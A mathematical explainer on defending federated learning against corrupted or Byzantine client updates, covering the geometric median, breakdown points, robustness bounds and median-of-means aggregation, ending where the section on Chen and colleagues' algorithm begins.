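# Geometric Median and Median-of-Means Aggregation of Model Updates

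## Averaging client updates and how one bad client breaks it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays on many separate devices, called clients. The clients may be phones, or computers at hospitals and banks whose rules forbid them to pool their records. A central server holds the model and sends it to the clients. Each client trains it on local data and returns a long vector of numbers, its *update*, and the server combines the updates into one change to the model. Distributed learning inside a data centre works in much the same way, except that one owner controls all the machines.

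Servers usually combine client updates by averaging them, but a single extreme update can move the average arbitrarily far. Geometric-median and median-of-means aggregation replace the average and aim to keep the result near the honest updates when some clients send bad ones.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name federated learning and its standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people actually type, but that text includes passwords. The model's parameters are $\theta$, a list of $d$ numbers. One round runs as follows.

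1. The server picks a random group of $n$ clients and broadcasts the current $\theta$ to them.
2. Client $i$, which holds $N_i$ data samples, takes several local steps of stochastic gradient descent. At each step it computes a gradient (the direction in which the model's error on a small batch of data rises fastest) and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. It ends at its own parameters $\theta_i$.
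3. The client reports the change $u_i = \theta_i - \theta$. The server adds the weighted mean of the changes to the model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i u_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{N_i}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of samples that the $n$ clients hold between them, so that the weights add up to one.

In the original algorithm, the clients send $\theta_i$ and the server averages whole models. The result is the same because every client started from the same $\theta$. The quality of the average depends heavily on this common start. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. When the networks started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same ones, the average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network.

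A client could also skip the local training and send one gradient $g_i$ computed over all its data, a variant McMahan and colleagues call FedSGD. One local step over all the data with step size $\eta$ gives $u_i = -\eta g_i$, so the gradient and the parameter change carry the same information. After many local steps, the total change no longer corresponds to the gradient at any one point, because each step starts from a slightly different model. Clients still train locally because it saves communication. A phone may upload at 1 MB per second or less and join only a few rounds a day, and local training cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in McMahan and colleagues' experiments.

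Whether a server aggregates gradients or locally trained parameters affects which guarantees apply. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, study the aggregation of gradients. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, study the aggregation of locally trained parameters. A theorem about noisy copies of one true gradient does not automatically cover parameters produced by several separate training runs.

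### One client can choose the average

McMahan and colleagues mention clients that send corrupted updates and set the problem aside as beyond their scope. It is a serious one. Suppose clients $1$ to $n-1$ are honest and client $n$ wants the weighted mean to come out as some vector $v$. It sends

$$u_n = \frac{1}{w_n}\Big(v - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} w_i u_i\Big),$$

and when the server adds everything up, the honest terms cancel and $v$ remains. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, state this as a lemma about every rule that multiplies the updates by fixed non-zero numbers and sums them, so no clever choice of weights helps. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, writes out the same attack for FedAvg's unequal weights. In the language of robust statistics the mean has a breakdown point of zero, the breakdown point being the smallest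 share of inputs that one must change to push an aggregate arbitrarily far.

If $\bar u$ is the weighted mean of the honest updates, the formula rearranges to $u_n = \bar u + (v - \bar u)/w_n$. With 100 equally weighted clients, the bad client must send an update 100 away from the honest mean to move the average by 1. This distance grows with the number of clients, but a plain average doesn't limit the size of an update. To make the average exactly $v$, the bad client must also know what the others sent. A rough guess is enough for most purposes, and a client that only wants to ruin the training doesn't need to know anything about the other updates.

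Some obvious fixes fail. The server could give the bad client a weight of zero, but only if it knows which client is bad. It could average a random subset of the updates, but Chen and colleagues point out that this does not help against an attacker who knows the server's random choices. It could also pick the submitted update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, but Blanchard and colleagues show that this rule tolerates one bad client and fails against two.

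A numerical example illustrates their argument. Suppose ten clients send updates that lie on a line. Eight are honest and send values of about 0, while two corrupted clients send 900 and 100. The average of all ten is 100. The server selects the update with the smallest total squared distance to the others, so it picks the corrupted 100, whose total is about 720,000, over an honest update, whose total is about 820,000. If the corrupted clients sent 9,000 and 1,000 instead, the server would select 1,000. If the server summed plain distances, the totals would be about 1,600 for the corrupted 100 and 1,000 for an honest update, so an honest update would be selected. Squaring the distances gives remote points more influence. The ordinary mean has the same weakness because it is the point that minimises the sum of squared distances.

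### Corrupted clients and Byzantine clients

A *corrupted client* is one whose update may be any vector, whether through fault or malice. The definition covers both because a broken sensor or a bug in a cheap phone can do as much harm as an attacker. Pillutla and colleagues classify the causes by what each requires the client to be able to do.

Data poisoning is the least demanding attack. The client tampers with its training data and then trains as instructed. In a label-flipping attack, it puts wrong labels on its examples so that the shared model learns to misclassify a chosen class. The client may fix the poisoned data before training starts or change them each round after looking at the current model. Either way, real training produces the update, which limits how unusual it can be.

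In update poisoning, also called model poisoning, the client skips training and sends any vector it chooses. The attack in the formula above is an example. Data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning, because a client can always directly submit the vector that poisoned data would have produced. Attackers also combine the two. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* describes a backdoor attack, which plants a specific wrong behaviour, in which the client trains on a mix of correct and mislabelled data and then uses a method much like Blanchard and colleagues' to force the result through the average. A false update does not have to be large. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) reports an attack that stays hidden by altering only a small fraction of the update's entries.

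A *Byzantine client* may do all of this and also break the protocol at any other step, in collusion with other Byzantine clients and with full knowledge of the system. The term comes from research on fault-tolerant computing, and authors apply it with varying strictness. Chen and colleagues assume that Byzantine machines know all $N$ data samples, the server's program and its random bits, and that a different set of up to $q$ machines may be Byzantine in each round. But each machine in their system only sends one vector per round, so there is no other step to break. In RFA (Robust Federated Aggregation), the method of Pillutla and colleagues, clients also help with the aggregation over several exchanges, and a client could cheat there too. Pillutla and colleagues therefore claim protection against corrupted updates and explicitly exclude Byzantine clients. What "Byzantine robustness" covers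 in a given paper thus depends on which steps its clients perform.

### Why honest updates disagree

Telling liars apart would be simple if all honest clients sent the same vector. They never do, even with no attacker around.

One reason is sampling noise. Each client estimates the true gradient from a limited number of examples. Blanchard and colleagues model honest gradients as independent draws centred on the true gradient, with an expected squared distance of $d\sigma^2$ from it, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\sigma$ measures the noise in a single coordinate. The typical distance is then about $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. One of McMahan and colleagues' digit-recognition networks, small by current standards, has 1,663,370 parameters, so an honest update for it would lie roughly 1,290 $\sigma$ from the true gradient, although each coordinate is off by only about $\sigma$. A corrupted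 client can put an error of the same length into one harmful direction and look ordinary when judged by distance alone. Larger batches reduce the noise slowly, since a hundred times more data per gradient shrinks it only ten times.

The other reason is that clients hold different data, which is usually called *heterogeneity*, and collecting more samples from the same clients will not remove it. People type in different languages and photograph different things, and some use the device far more than others. Malinovskii (2026) notes in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* that when clients train locally for many steps, their models move towards entirely different optima. An honest phone whose owner writes in a minority dialect may well send the update farthest from the others in that round. The server never sees the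 data, so it has to judge the update from the vector alone.

No aggregation rule avoids this problem completely. The journal version of *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2022) cites a lower bound for a simplified case with $n$ clients and $d$ coordinates, in which honest updates scatter around a mean with variance $\sigma^2$ per coordinate and a share $\alpha$ of the updates comes from another source. With constant probability, the squared error of any aggregate is at least a constant times $\sigma^2 \max(\alpha^2, d/n)$. Adding clients reduces $d/n$ but not $\alpha^2$, so for a fixed corrupted share the bound never falls below a constant times $\sigma^2\alpha^2$, which grows with the variance of the honest updates.

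This is why researchers now mostly treat the problem as one of estimation. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, for example, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) judge a rule by how accurately it estimates a mean when there are adversaries. A rule can do well on that measure without identifying any of them.

### Two replacements and their history

The *geometric median* of the updates is the point with the smallest total Euclidean distance to them. A distant update pulls on it no harder than a nearby one, so corrupted clients cannot move it arbitrarily far if they hold less than half of the total weight.

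*Median of means* splits the clients into batches, averages the updates within each batch and takes the geometric median of the batch averages. Averaging first cancels part of the noise in honest clients' updates, but one corrupted client can spoil its batch's average.

The geometric median problem dates to the early seventeenth century, when Pierre de Fermat asked for the point with the smallest total distance to three given points in a plane. Evangelista Torricelli found it with ruler and compass by drawing an equilateral triangle outward on each side of the given triangle and a circle around each new triangle. The three circles meet at the answer if every angle of the original triangle is less than 120 degrees. Early in the twentieth century, the German economist Alfred Weber used a weighted version with more points to decide where to place a facility. Beck and Sabach (2014) recount in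 *Weiszfeld's Method* that in 1937 the Hungarian mathematician Endre Weiszfeld published three proofs of a theorem about this point, a theorem that Sturm had already proved in 1884. One of Weiszfeld's proofs contained a sequence of repeated weighted averages that converges to the point, and that sequence is the algorithm people still use. Few people noticed it, and Harold Kuhn and Robert Kuenne reinvented it in 1962. By Weiszfeld's own later account, Kuhn learned of the earlier work when someone at his talk in Budapest wrote Weiszfeld's new name, "VAZSONYI", on the blackboard.

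Median of means has a separate origin, which Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, traces to a book on optimisation by Nemirovski and Yudin that appeared in English in 1983. It was meant to estimate a mean reliably from data that occasionally contain enormous values. Any one block of such data may have a misleading average, but the median of the block averages goes wrong only if about half of the blocks have misleading averages. The original method worked on single numbers. Minsker extended it to vectors by replacing the ordinary median with the geometric median, and noted that separate processors could compute the block estimates in parallel.

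Machine learning researchers quickly adopted this idea. In *Distributed Robust Learning* (2014), Feng, Xu and Mannor had each machine solve the entire learning problem on its share of the data, then combined the results with a geometric median. Their scheme communicates only once, but Chen and colleagues observe that such one-shot methods need far more samples on each machine than the model has parameters, and phones do not have that many. In 2017 Chen and colleagues therefore applied the geometric median of batch means to the gradients in every round of training. The same year, Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which ignores remote points by selecting the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours. In 2019 Pillutla and colleagues brought the geometric median to federated learning with RFA, which keeps FedAvg's local training but replaces the mean with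 a few rounds of Weiszfeld's averaging. This form suits secure aggregation, the cryptographic protocol that reveals only sums or averages to the server.

These authors all use different letters. Chen and colleagues, for instance, write $m$ for the number of machines, and Pillutla and colleagues write $\rho$ for the corrupted share. One set of symbols can serve for all of them:

| Symbol | Meaning |
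|---|---|
| $n$ | clients whose updates the server combines in a round |
| $q$ | corrupted clients among them |
| $\alpha$ | corrupted share: $q/n$, or the corrupted clients' total weight where weights differ |
| $N$, $N_i$ | data samples in total, and on client $i$ |
| $d$ | model parameters, and so the length of every update |
| $\theta$ | the current model parameters |
| $u_i$ | the update from client $i$, either a gradient or a parameter change |
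| $w_i$ | the weight of client $i$: $N_i/N$ in FedAvg, $1/n$ if all clients count equally |
| $k$, $b$ | number of batches and clients per batch, with $n = kb$; $k = 1$ gives the mean and $k = n$ the plain geometric median |

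## The geometric median and its breakdown point of one half

Written as a formula, the geometric median of the updates $u_1,\dots,u_n$ is the point

$$m=\arg\min_{z\in\mathbb{R}^d}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\|z-u_i\| .$$

With unequal weights, each distance is multiplied by $w_i$, and the fractions of clients given below become fractions of the total weight. The mean minimises the same sum with each distance squared.

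### The balance condition

A mechanical model shows the effect of squaring the distances. A table has a hole at the position of each update, and a string passes through each hole. One knot joins the upper ends of the strings, and equal weights hang from the lower ends. Without friction, the knot comes to rest at the geometric median. Every string pulls with the same force, whatever its length. In the model for the mean, springs that pull in proportion to their length replace the strings, so one very long spring outpulls all the others.

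In symbols, the slope of $\|z-u_i\|$ is a vector of length one pointing from $u_i$ towards $z$. At the minimum the slopes cancel:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_i-m}{\|u_i-m\|}=0 .$$

Solving for the $m$ in the numerators gives

$$m=\frac{\sum_i u_i/\|u_i-m\|}{\sum_i 1/\|u_i-m\|},$$

so the geometric median is a weighted average of the updates in which remote ones count for less. Minsker notes that it therefore lies in the convex hull of the updates, the smallest convex region that contains them all. That hull stretches to the corrupted updates too, so this fact alone protects against nothing.

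The balance condition needs an amendment when the median sits exactly on an update, because one of the fractions becomes 0/0. Vardi and Zhang (2000), in *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth*, give the exact rule (L1-median is the statisticians' name for the geometric median). Suppose $c_j$ clients sent exactly the vector $u_j$. Then $u_j$ is the geometric median if and only if

$$\Big\|\sum_{u_i\neq u_j}\frac{u_i-u_j}{\|u_i-u_j\|}\Big\|\le c_j .$$

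The left side is the combined pull of the other updates, and the right side acts like friction holding the knot in place. This explains the 120-degree condition in Fermat's triangle problem. The sum of two unit vectors has length 1 when the angle between them is 120 degrees and is shorter when the angle is wider, so a corner of at least 120 degrees is itself the solution. The rule also implies that any vector sent by half of the clients is a geometric median, since the sum of the remaining unit vectors has length at most $n/2$.

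Vardi and Zhang also establish when the geometric median is unique. If the updates do not all lie on one line, the sum of distances is strictly convex and has a single minimum. If they do, the geometric median is the ordinary one-dimensional median along that line, and with an even number of updates every point between the middle two may be a median. Three or more honest updates with a million noisy coordinates will not line up by chance, but two updates always lie on a line, so a server combining only two vectors needs a convention for choosing a median.

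### Three honest clients and one attacker

Suppose three honest clients send $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and an attacker sends $(a,a)$. For every $a$ above 1, the geometric median is $(1,1)$. The balance condition holds there because $(0,0)$ and $(a,a)$ lie in opposite directions from $(1,1)$, as do $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so the four unit vectors cancel in pairs. Raising $a$ from 10 to a billion moves the attacker's update farther from $(1,1)$ but doesn't change its direction, so the median stays the same. But the mean is $\big(\tfrac{2+a}{4},\tfrac{2+a}{4}\big)$, which moves from $(3,3)$ at $a=10$ to $(25.5,25.5)$ at $a=100$.

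The attacker still moves the geometric median by about 0.82 from its value for the three honest updates alone, which is $(0.42,0.42)$, or $1-1/\sqrt3$ in each coordinate. The mean of the honest updates is $(0.67,0.67)$.

The attacker here can do more damage by copying an honest update than by sending a huge vector. By Vardi and Zhang's rule, $q$ corrupted clients who all send the same vector $y$ make $y$ the median exactly when the honest updates' combined pull at $y$ is at most $q$ (an honest update already at $y$ counts on the attackers' side). Sending different vectors wouldn't let them reach any other point, because the sum of $q$ unit vectors has length at most $q$. For the three honest updates and one attacker, the reachable region is the honest triangle, including its edges and corners. The attacker therefore does best by copying the honest update $(2,0)$. The median then lands on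 $(2,0)$, which is 1.63 from the honest median and twice as far from it as $(1,1)$. Inspecting that vector can't expose the attacker, because an honest client sent the same one.

Other rules go by similar names, and the same four points tell them apart.

| Rule | What it minimises | Honest three only | With an attacker at (100, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | sum of squared distances | (0.67, 0.67) | (25.5, 25.5) |
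| Geometric median | sum of distances | (0.42, 0.42) | (1, 1) |
| Coordinate-wise median | sum of absolute differences, each coordinate separately | (0, 0) | (1, 1), taking midpoints |
| Medoid | sum of distances, but only over the received updates | (0, 0) | (2, 0) or (0, 2), tied |

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of the first entries, then of the second entries, and so on. It depends on the choice of axes, whereas rotating all the updates rotates their geometric median in the same way. The coordinate-wise median can also lack a property that all the updates share. For the honest updates $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, it is $(0,0,0)$, although the entries of each update add up to 1. Their geometric median is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, whose entries do add up to 1.

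The medoid returns one of the received updates, so it discards whatever the other clients could have contributed by averaging. Some papers call a rule of this kind "GeoMed", and their results say little about the geometric median. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Federated Chain*, which combines federated learning with a blockchain, list a "Geometric Median (GeoMed)" among their baselines. Their formula for it selects the received update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. That is not quite the medoid either, because of the square. Writing $\bar u$ for the mean of all updates,

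$$\sum_{j}\|u_i-u_j\|^2=n\,\|u_i-\bar u\|^2+\sum_j\|u_j-\bar u\|^2 ,$$

and the last sum is the same for every $i$. The rule therefore picks the update nearest the plain mean, and the attacker controls the plain mean. It is the rule that Blanchard and colleagues showed to fail against two colluding clients.

In tests without an attacker, García-Márquez and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 75 clients per round. Its final accuracy was 84% with this GeoMed, 84% with Krum, which also returns a single update, and 97% with the plain average. GeoMed and Krum probably did worse because they keep only one of the 75 updates, whereas the real geometric median uses all of them.

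### Why one half is the limit

The breakdown point of an aggregate of $n$ client updates is the smallest fraction $j/n$ of updates whose replacement can move the aggregate arbitrarily far. For the mean it is $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows.

*Breakdown points of affine equivariant estimators of multivariate location and covariance matrices* (Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw, 1991) proves that no translation-equivariant rule has a breakdown point above $\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor/n$, and that the geometric median reaches this value. For 100 clients, this value is 50/100. *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Rousseeuw, 2005) traces the upper bound to work by David Donoho in 1982.

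A rule is translation-equivariant if adding the same vector to every update adds that vector to the result. Without a condition like this, a rule can achieve a perfect breakdown point by returning zero in every round, which leaves the model unchanged.

Replacing half of the updates can push the output of any translation-equivariant rule arbitrarily far. To prove this, let $n$ be even and let half of the clients add the same vector $v$ to their updates, giving a list $A$. Subtracting $v$ from every entry of $A$ gives a list $B$, in which those clients have their original updates back and the others are off by $-v$. Each list therefore keeps half of the original updates. The lists differ by exactly $v$, so by equivariance their outputs also differ by $v$, and at least one output is at least $\|v\|/2$ away from the original output. Nothing limits the length of $v$, so that distance can be arbitrarily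 large. With an odd number of clients, one of the lists has to replace $(n+1)/2$ updates. The argument works because, when the two groups are equal in size, nothing in the vectors shows which group is honest. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) gives the argument for a much wider class of rules.

The geometric median can fail when half of the clients send the same distant vector, because that vector is then a geometric median by Vardi and Zhang's rule.

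Davies and Gather add that statisticians generally do not regard the geometric median as a satisfactory measure of location, because it is not affine equivariant. If one coordinate is rescaled, say from metres to millimetres, the new geometric median is generally not the old one with that coordinate rescaled. In a neural network, a layer whose parameters differ a lot between clients therefore dominates the distances, and the other layers have little effect on which updates count as remote.

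In federated learning, though, an affine-equivariant rule would not be robust. Davies and Gather show that for $d+1$ points at the corners of a regular simplex (a triangle in the plane, a tetrahedron in space), no affine-equivariant rule has a breakdown point above $1/(d+1)$. Their symmetry argument gives a stronger result when there are more parameters than clients. The $n$ updates then normally form the corners of a simplex, and for every reordering of the corners some affine map carries it out. An affine-equivariant rule that does not depend on the order of the clients must return the one point that all these maps leave fixed, which is the mean. For 100 clients and a million parameters, such a rule is therefore the plain average, with a breakdown point of 1/100.

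### How far the median can move

A breakdown point of one half promises only that the displacement is finite. For an actual distance, pick any reference point $z$, such as the true gradient or the average of the honest updates. Let $D=\|m-z\|$, let $H$ be the set of honest clients, numbering $(1-\alpha)n$, and let $\alpha n$ clients be corrupted. Since $m$ minimises the sum of distances, its total is no larger than that of $z$:

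$$\sum_{i}\|m-u_i\|\le\sum_{i}\|z-u_i\| .$$

The triangle inequality gives $\|m-u_i\|\ge D-\|z-u_i\|$, which is the useful form for honest clients. It also gives $\|m-u_i\|\ge\|z-u_i\|-D$, the useful form for corrupted ones. Substituting both, the distances from $z$ to the corrupted updates appear on each side and cancel, however large they are. What remains is

$$(1-2\alpha)\,n\,D\le 2\sum_{i\in H}\|z-u_i\| ,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D\le\frac{2(1-\alpha)}{1-2\alpha}\times(\text{average honest distance from } z).$$

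The average honest distance is at most the largest one, $r$, so $2(1-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$ is a valid robustness constant. The denominator reaches zero at $\alpha=\tfrac12$, which matches the breakdown point. This bound applies to the exact minimiser, and a solver that stops early adds further error.

This constant is the best possible for a general $z$ when the bound uses the honest clients' average distance from $z$. Suppose that, of ten clients, five honest ones send 0, four honest ones send 1, and a corrupted one also sends 1. The corrupted client sends the same value as four honest clients, but this creates a tie, so every number from 0 to 1 is a geometric median. The honest clients' average distance from $z=0$ is $4/9$, while the median may be $1$ away, which is $2.25$ times as far. The formula gives exactly 2.25 at $\alpha=0.1$.

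Minsker's lemma uses the largest honest distance $r$ instead and has a much smaller constant:

$$D\le\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}\;r .$$

Its proof works with directions. Suppose the median lies outside the ball of radius $r$ around $z$. Seen from $m$, every honest update lies inside that ball, so the angle between the direction to the update and the direction to $z$ has a cosine of at least $\sqrt{1-r^2/D^2}$. The honest clients therefore pull the median towards $z$ with a total force of at least $(1-\alpha)n\sqrt{1-r^2/D^2}$, while the corrupted clients can pull the other way with at most $\alpha n$. Balance requires

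$$(1-\alpha)\sqrt{1-r^2/D^2}\le\alpha ,$$

and solving for $D$ gives the bound. It holds with equality if the honest updates sit where lines from $m$ just touch the ball, evenly spread around it, with the corrupted ones straight behind $m$. So this constant can't be lowered either, as long as $r$ is all that one knows about the honest clients.

| Corrupted share $\alpha$ | $2(1-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$, triangle inequality | $(1-\alpha)/\sqrt{1-2\alpha}$, Minsker |
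|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.25 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 3.00 | 1.06 |
| 0.40 | 6.00 | 1.34 |
| 0.49 | 51.0 | 3.61 |

Which bound is tighter depends on the honest updates. Suppose 89 of 90 honest updates lie within distance 1 of $z$, one honest straggler lies at distance 1,000, and 10 further clients are corrupted. The average honest distance from $z$ is about 12, so the triangle-inequality bound is about 27, against 1,006 from Minsker's formula with $r=1{,}000$. But Minsker's lemma depends only on how many updates lie farther than $r$ from $z$, not on which clients are honest. The straggler can therefore be counted with the corrupted clients, which gives a bound of 1.01 with $\alpha=0.11$ and $r=1$.

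### Two restatements from 2026

In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) study training in which the server takes steps of fixed length along an aggregated momentum vector (a running average of gradients). They call an aggregation rule robust with coefficient $\kappa$ if its distance from the honest mean is at most $\kappa$ times the average distance of an honest update from that mean. For the geometric median they prove $\kappa=2\big(1+\tfrac{q}{n-2q}\big)$ by the same steps as above. With $\alpha=q/n$, this equals the triangle-inequality constant $2(1-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$.

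The factor 2 is unnecessary in their setting. When $z$ is the honest mean, the honest clients' distances from $m$ sum to at least $(1-\alpha)nD$, because the average length of a set of vectors is never less than the length of their average. Using this in place of the triangle inequality for the honest clients gives

$$\|m-\bar u_H\|\le\frac{1-\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\times(\text{average honest distance from }\bar u_H),$$

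where $\bar u_H$ is the honest mean. In the ten-client vote, the median at 1 lies $5/9$ from the honest mean of $4/9$, and the honest clients' average distance from it is $40/81$. The ratio is 1.125, exactly $0.9/0.8$, so nothing more can be saved. The halving carries over to training. Bolatov and colleagues prove that the gradient's length falls to a floor of $4\kappa\zeta$, where $\zeta$ bounds how much the honest clients' true gradients differ. At $\alpha=0.1$ the floor drops from $9\zeta$ to $4.5\zeta$.

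For the coordinate-wise median they obtain the same $\kappa$ multiplied by $\sqrt d$, and they contrast this with the "dimension-independent" robustness of the geometric median. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the $\sqrt d$ comes from how they convert sums over coordinates into Euclidean lengths. Squaring each coordinate's bound before summing shows that the coordinate-wise median's error is at most $\kappa$ times the root-mean-square distance of the honest updates from their mean, with no $\sqrt d$. When the noise puts all honest updates at similar distances from their mean, the root-mean-square and average distances are nearly equal.

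Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026) prove in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* that the geometric median lies within $2(1-\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$ radii of the centre of the smallest ball enclosing the honest updates, where $\alpha$ is the corrupted share. They also build an example, with $\alpha$ near one third, in which the median lies 1.086 radii from the centre, and so outside the ball. At $\alpha = 1/3$ their bound is 4 radii. Minsker's lemma applies to any reference point, including this centre, and lowers the bound to 1.15 radii, not far above the 1.086 in their example.

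Cambus and colleagues propose a rule with a guarantee below $\sqrt2$ radii for any honest majority. Minsker's constant also gives the geometric median a guarantee below $\sqrt2$ radii whenever the corrupted share is below $\sqrt2-1$, about 41%. Their rule also requires the smallest enclosing ball of every set of $n-q$ updates, which is about 17 trillion sets for 100 clients with 10 corrupted. For the medoid, they prove a guarantee of $(3-2\alpha)/(1-2\alpha)$ radii, which is 3.5 at $\alpha=0.1$, and show that no guarantee of 2 radii or less can hold for every honest majority.

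The geometric median does not give the stronger guarantee that the output stays inside the convex hull of the *honest* updates. In Cambus and colleagues' counterexample, $q+1$ clients send $(0,0)$, $q$ clients send $(1,0)$ and $q$ clients send $(0,1)$. If the last group is corrupted, the honest hull is the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, but for large $q$ the median is near $(0.21,0.21)$. No rule can guarantee an output inside the honest hull in general unless $n$ exceeds $(d+1)q$. For the digit-recognition network with 1,663,370 parameters, tolerating a single corrupted client would require more than 1.66 million clients. For all but very small models, the only realistic goal is an output near the honest updates, though it may lie outside their hull.

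### Bounded does not mean small

None of the geometric median's constants contains $d$. The distances that they multiply do grow with $d$, and so does the damage.

Suppose that the honest updates' sampling noise is Gaussian and independent, with size $\sigma$ in each coordinate. For large $d$, nearly all of them then lie at the typical distance $\sigma\sqrt d$ from the true gradient, in directions almost perpendicular to one another. Let the corrupted clients agree on one direction and all send vectors far out along it. By symmetry, the median moves from the honest mean some distance $s$ in that direction. Every honest update then lies about $\sqrt{d\sigma^2+s^2}$ from the median, and its unit vector points back with a component that averages $s/\sqrt{d\sigma^2+s^2}$. The corrupted unit vectors point forward with the full length 1. Balance requires

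$$(1-\alpha)\frac{s}{\sqrt{d\sigma^2+s^2}}=\alpha ,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s=\frac{\alpha\,\sigma\sqrt d}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}} .$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, $\sigma=1$ and a million parameters, the shift is about 112. When there are many clients, no attack shifts the median further under this kind of noise, because the sum of $\alpha n$ unit vectors is longest when they all point the same way. Minsker's bound for the same case is 1.01 times the typical honest distance of 1,000, or about nine times the shift. The bound is larger because it also covers honest updates that all lean to one side, which independent noise never produces.

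Whether 112 is a lot depends on how accurate the server could have been without attackers. The mean of 100 honest updates misses the true gradient by about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}=100$, and the mean of 10,000 misses it by about 10. With 100 clients, the attack thus adds an error of roughly the same size as the noise that was there anyway, and since the two are nearly perpendicular, the total comes to about 150. With 10,000 clients the honest noise has almost vanished, but the shift is still 112. The two are equal at

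$$n=\frac{1-2\alpha}{\alpha^2},$$

and $d$ has dropped out. At $\alpha=0.1$ this is 80 clients, and at $\alpha=0.01$ it is 9,800. Beyond that number, extra clients do little good unless they also dilute the corrupted share. The lower bound that Pillutla and colleagues cite for any aggregate has no such $\sqrt d$ in the part that depends on $\alpha$, so with many clients the geometric median falls well short of what is possible in principle.

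The corrupted clients don't need remote vectors for this, because only the direction of their updates from the median matters. They can place their updates 1,000 from the honest mean, as far out as any honest update, and still shift the median by 112. Updates at that distance would shift the plain mean by only $0.1\times1{,}000=100$, so against attackers who match the honest clients' distance, the geometric median is slightly worse than no defence. It becomes better once the corrupted updates lie more than $\sigma\sqrt d/\sqrt{1-2\alpha}$ from the honest mean, here about 1,118, and its advantage grows without limit as they move farther away.

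The attackers choose the direction, and the obvious choice is opposite to the true gradient. If the gradient is shorter than 112, this attack makes the median of many updates point the wrong way, and the server's step increases the model's error. Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, so an attack of fixed strength does the most relative harm late in training.

The coordinate-wise median does not avoid this problem. If the attackers push every coordinate, each coordinate's median moves to the point with half of all updates, honest and malicious, on each side. At $\alpha=0.1$, this point is about 0.14 $\sigma$ from the honest centre. Over a million coordinates, the Euclidean shift is about 140 $\sigma$. The medoid does worse, since even an honest update lies about 1,000 $\sigma$ from the true mean.

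Real noise differs between coordinates, and its effect then depends on the total variance, the sum of the variances of all $d$ coordinates. The square root of that total replaces $\sigma\sqrt d$ in the formula for $s$, as long as the noise has many directions. If only 10,000 of the million coordinates were noisy, the shift would fall from 112 to about 11. Minsker and Strawn (2023), in *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation*, derive error bounds for the geometric median of block averages that contain the total variance and the variance in the noisiest single direction, but not $d$ itself. Such bounds are often correctly described as dimension-free, but they still grow with $d$ when the noise is spread evenly over all coordinates, because the total variance is then $d\sigma^2$.

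The shift is also proportional to $\sigma$, so when clients compute their gradients on larger batches, it shrinks as slowly as the noise does.

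## Median of means: averaging workers in batches first

The damage that corrupted clients can do to a geometric median is proportional to $\sigma$, the noise in the honest updates. Median of means reduces this noise before taking the median. Averaging a batch of $b$ independent updates divides their noise by $\sqrt b$, so averages of four honest updates lie half as far from the true gradient as single updates do.

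Averaging in batches also reduces the number of corrupted clients the rule can tolerate. One corrupted client spoils its whole batch, so the median of the averages is safe only while fewer than half of the $k$ batches contain one. In the worst case every corrupted client is in a different batch, so the rule is guaranteed to tolerate $q$ corrupted clients only when $q < k/2$.

### What each batch size tolerates

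For 100 clients the trade looks like this:

| Clients per batch $b$ | Batches $k$ | Noise left in a batch average | Largest $q$ that is always safe | Largest $q$ that leaves most batches clean on average, if batches are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $\sigma$ | 49 | 49 |
| 2 | 50 | $0.71\sigma$ | 24 | 29 |
| 4 | 25 | $0.50\sigma$ | 12 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 | $0.45\sigma$ | 9 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | $0.32\sigma$ | 4 | 6 |
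| 20 | 5 | $0.22\sigma$ | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | $0.10\sigma$ | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the plain geometric median, and the bottom row is the plain mean, because the geometric median of a single average is that average. In the rows between them, the breakdown point is roughly $1/(2b)$, so doubling the batch size halves the number of corrupted clients the server can tolerate but reduces the noise by only 29%.

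The last column shows how much random batching helps on average. If the server draws new batches at random in each round, some corrupted clients land in the same batch, so they corrupt fewer batches in total. With batches of four and 15 corrupted clients, an average of 12 of the 25 batches contain a corrupted client, but in 37% of rounds the number is 13 or more, which is a majority. One such round is enough for the corrupted clients to move the model anywhere.

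### Chen and colleagues' algorithm

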